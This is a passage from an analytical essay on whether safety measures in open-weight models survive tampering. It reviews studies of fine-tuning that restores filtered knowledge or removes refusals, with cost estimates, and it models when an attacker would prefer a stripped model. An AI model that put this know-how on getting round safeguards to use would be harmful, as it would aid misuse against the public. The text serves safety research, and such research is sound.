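Pretraining one model took about 15,600 hours on H100s, a chip widely used for AI training. If each token takes the same compute in pretraining and in the attack, the attack's 305 million tokens would take about 8.7 H100 hours. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reach a similar figure in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using the running times that O'Brien and colleagues report. They estimate that one such attack would take about ten hours on a slightly newer chip and cost $50, and they say that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. The true cost is higher if the filtered models had not fully caught up after 305 million tokens, but an attack ten times as long would still cost about $500.

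By the same arithmetic, the most compute-intensive filter that O'Brien and colleagues built used about 15 times as much compute as the attack, adding 0.83% to the compute needed for pretraining. They acknowledge that their models' resistance is not very large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

They expect data to be the greater obstacle. The 24,453 papers they used came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and they estimate that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Actually dangerous material may be even harder to collect than these stand-ins. Data is a much smaller obstacle to restoring general ability than to restoring missing knowledge, because almost any competent text helps to restore general ability.

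A model may not need to relearn missing knowledge if the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as unfiltered ones. A post-training defense made it harder for models to use the passage, but none of the defenses, alone or combined, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages. They also note that anyone who can find the passage could read it without the model.

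It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from the missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that filtering guarantees that the weights carry no information about the excluded text, but doesn't determine how quickly the model can learn that text later. When an unfiltered model's weights were re-expressed in a way that left its outputs unchanged, it relearned the subject more slowly than a filtered model, although it had lost no information. The number of training steps a model withstands therefore depends partly on the numerical form of the released weights, which an attacker can also change.

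Researchers later tried to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with up to 1 billion weights on text with the most medical documents removed, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. At regular intervals they also trained the models to predict some of the removed documents worse. They then measured how many tokens of medical text a model had to train on to predict such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text. The largest model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone.

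Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but had little effect on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. The most expensive recovery, in the largest model, took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79.

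| Study | Model | Training during the recovery | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights, filtered | 305 million tokens (full length of the attack) | 0.055% of tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights, filtered | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% of tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights, filtered and suppressed | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% of tokens |
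| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights, filtered protein model | 12–20 H100-hours | Under 0.5% of computing |

The shares are estimates based on each study's model size and training budget. They differ so much partly because the studies define recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with questions about the subject, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured only how well a model predicted medical text, which it can learn sooner. Still, all the shares are under 1%, and every recovery covered a single subject.

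Broad damage could cost far more to repair. If an attack wiped out a hundred subjects, and each took as much training to restore as the missing biology did, the repair would take about 30 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the pretraining run. That is about 870 H100-hours, or $3,500 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. For a model that cost $50 million to pretrain, the same 5.5% would come to $2.75 million, more than most attackers could afford. But no removal method in the published tests on ordinary open models came close to doing that much damage.

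It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to repair. In the protein models, the share of pretraining needed for recovery grew with model size. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed rose about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the pretraining text grew about ninefold, so the share fell. They also applied a weaker form of suppression to the largest model, which may explain part of the fall.

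Glarou and Jaggi's experiments on timing bear more directly on entanglement. At each model size, relearning was hardest when suppression started late in pretraining. In the larger models, starting early made relearning almost as hard and did less harm to biology and general knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, the features for medicine are not yet distinct from those for other subjects, so suppressing medicine disturbs both, and that larger models separate them sooner. If that is right and also holds for safe behavior, the sharing of features between safety and general capability that supporters of early safety training hope for may be strongest in small models and at the start of training.

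Safe behavior may differ from knowledge in this respect. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models by Maini and colleagues whose training data excluded harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise facts, which a model can learn from only a small set of documents, but not against tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, which require no particular facts. Refusal is a tendency, so we can infer little about how long it would last from the resistance of filtered models.

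### The attacker's other options

Even an expensive repair matters only if the attacker wants this particular model. Let P be the protected model's score on some test, L the loss when an attacker removes its safeguards, and R the number of points that repair wins back. Let U be the score of the best model already available without safeguards. The attacked model is the better choice only if

P − L + R > U

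which is the same as

R > L − (P − U)

Suppose the protected model scores 80% and the best unprotected model scores 74%. If removing safety lowers the protected model's score by 3 points, the attacker has the better model without any repair. If it lowers the score by 15 points, to 65%, the attacker must recover more than 9 of the lost points to beat the unprotected model.

A loss of capability therefore deters an attacker only if it exceeds the gap between the best protected open model and the best unprotected one, and if making up the difference costs more than the attacker would pay. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, and Maiwald and colleagues put the lag at a few months. Those figures don't measure the relevant gap, because an attacker who needs the weights must choose among open models.

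That gap is probably small now. Removing refusal from ordinary open models usually lowers their scores by a few points at most, so an altered copy of a leading open model is a strong unprotected model, and thousands of altered copies are already online. If one developer released a model that lost 20 points whenever somebody removed its safeguards, most attackers could switch to a rival's model with less protection.

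The loss would make much difference to what attackers could do only if the protected model were well ahead of its rivals or the leading developers all adopted the same protection. In either case, U would stay at the level of older models while P rose. With P at 94% and U still at 74%, an attacker could accept a 15-point loss, skip the repair and still have a model 5 points better than the alternative. The further protected models pull ahead, the larger the loss needed to cancel their advantage.

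### What a repair can miss

Supporters of entanglement can reply that these studies count a model as repaired when one score returns to its old level, and the score may recover before the ability does. For example, Glarou and Jaggi kept training their two largest models well past the point where the models matched an unfiltered model at predicting medical text, for about eight times as long in the largest. At the end, the models with suppressed medical knowledge still did worse on medical questions than models that had only been through filtering. This comparison uses one fine-tuning run per model.

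The choice of test can also hide a loss of capability. In the small Qwen model that learned from another model's reasoning, de la Fuente and Conmy saw a clear drop on GPQA but no clear difference on 400 questions from MMLU, the easier multiple-choice test that most removal studies use. An attacker who checked only MMLU would not notice the loss, and so would not try to repair it.

Restoring a lost capability can also weaken others. In one of the protein models, the training that restored performance on viral proteins made predictions for other proteins slightly worse. This side effect was about a tenth or less of the loss the training repaired, but it was larger than the effect of filtering on those other proteins.

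The difference between recovering a score and recovering the ability it measures probably matters most on long tasks, where small errors add up. None of these studies tested repaired models on a task as long as a week of programming, so they neither show nor rule out lasting damage.

### Whom the cost deters

A $50 computing cost would not stop anyone who knows how to repair the model, but many people don't know how. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers currently lack the skill or a suitable dataset to fine-tune a language model. The experiments with Qwen suggest that repair also takes some judgment, since a plausible choice of training answers left the model worse than before. Someone who wants help with a crime but can only download a model may give up if the altered version writes nonsense.

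Having to restore lost capability is weak protection for open-weight models, because a single altered copy can reach many users, as Tse and colleagues point out. It would deter unskilled attackers only until someone with the skill shared a repaired model.

A difficult repair can still give people time to prepare for what a model can do. If specialists needed two months instead of two days to produce a good altered version of a new model, others could, for example, use those two months to fix the software flaws it can find. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend combining safeguards inside the model with monitoring of how people modify and use open models, since the outcome depends on attackers' resources and aims, which the developer can't control.
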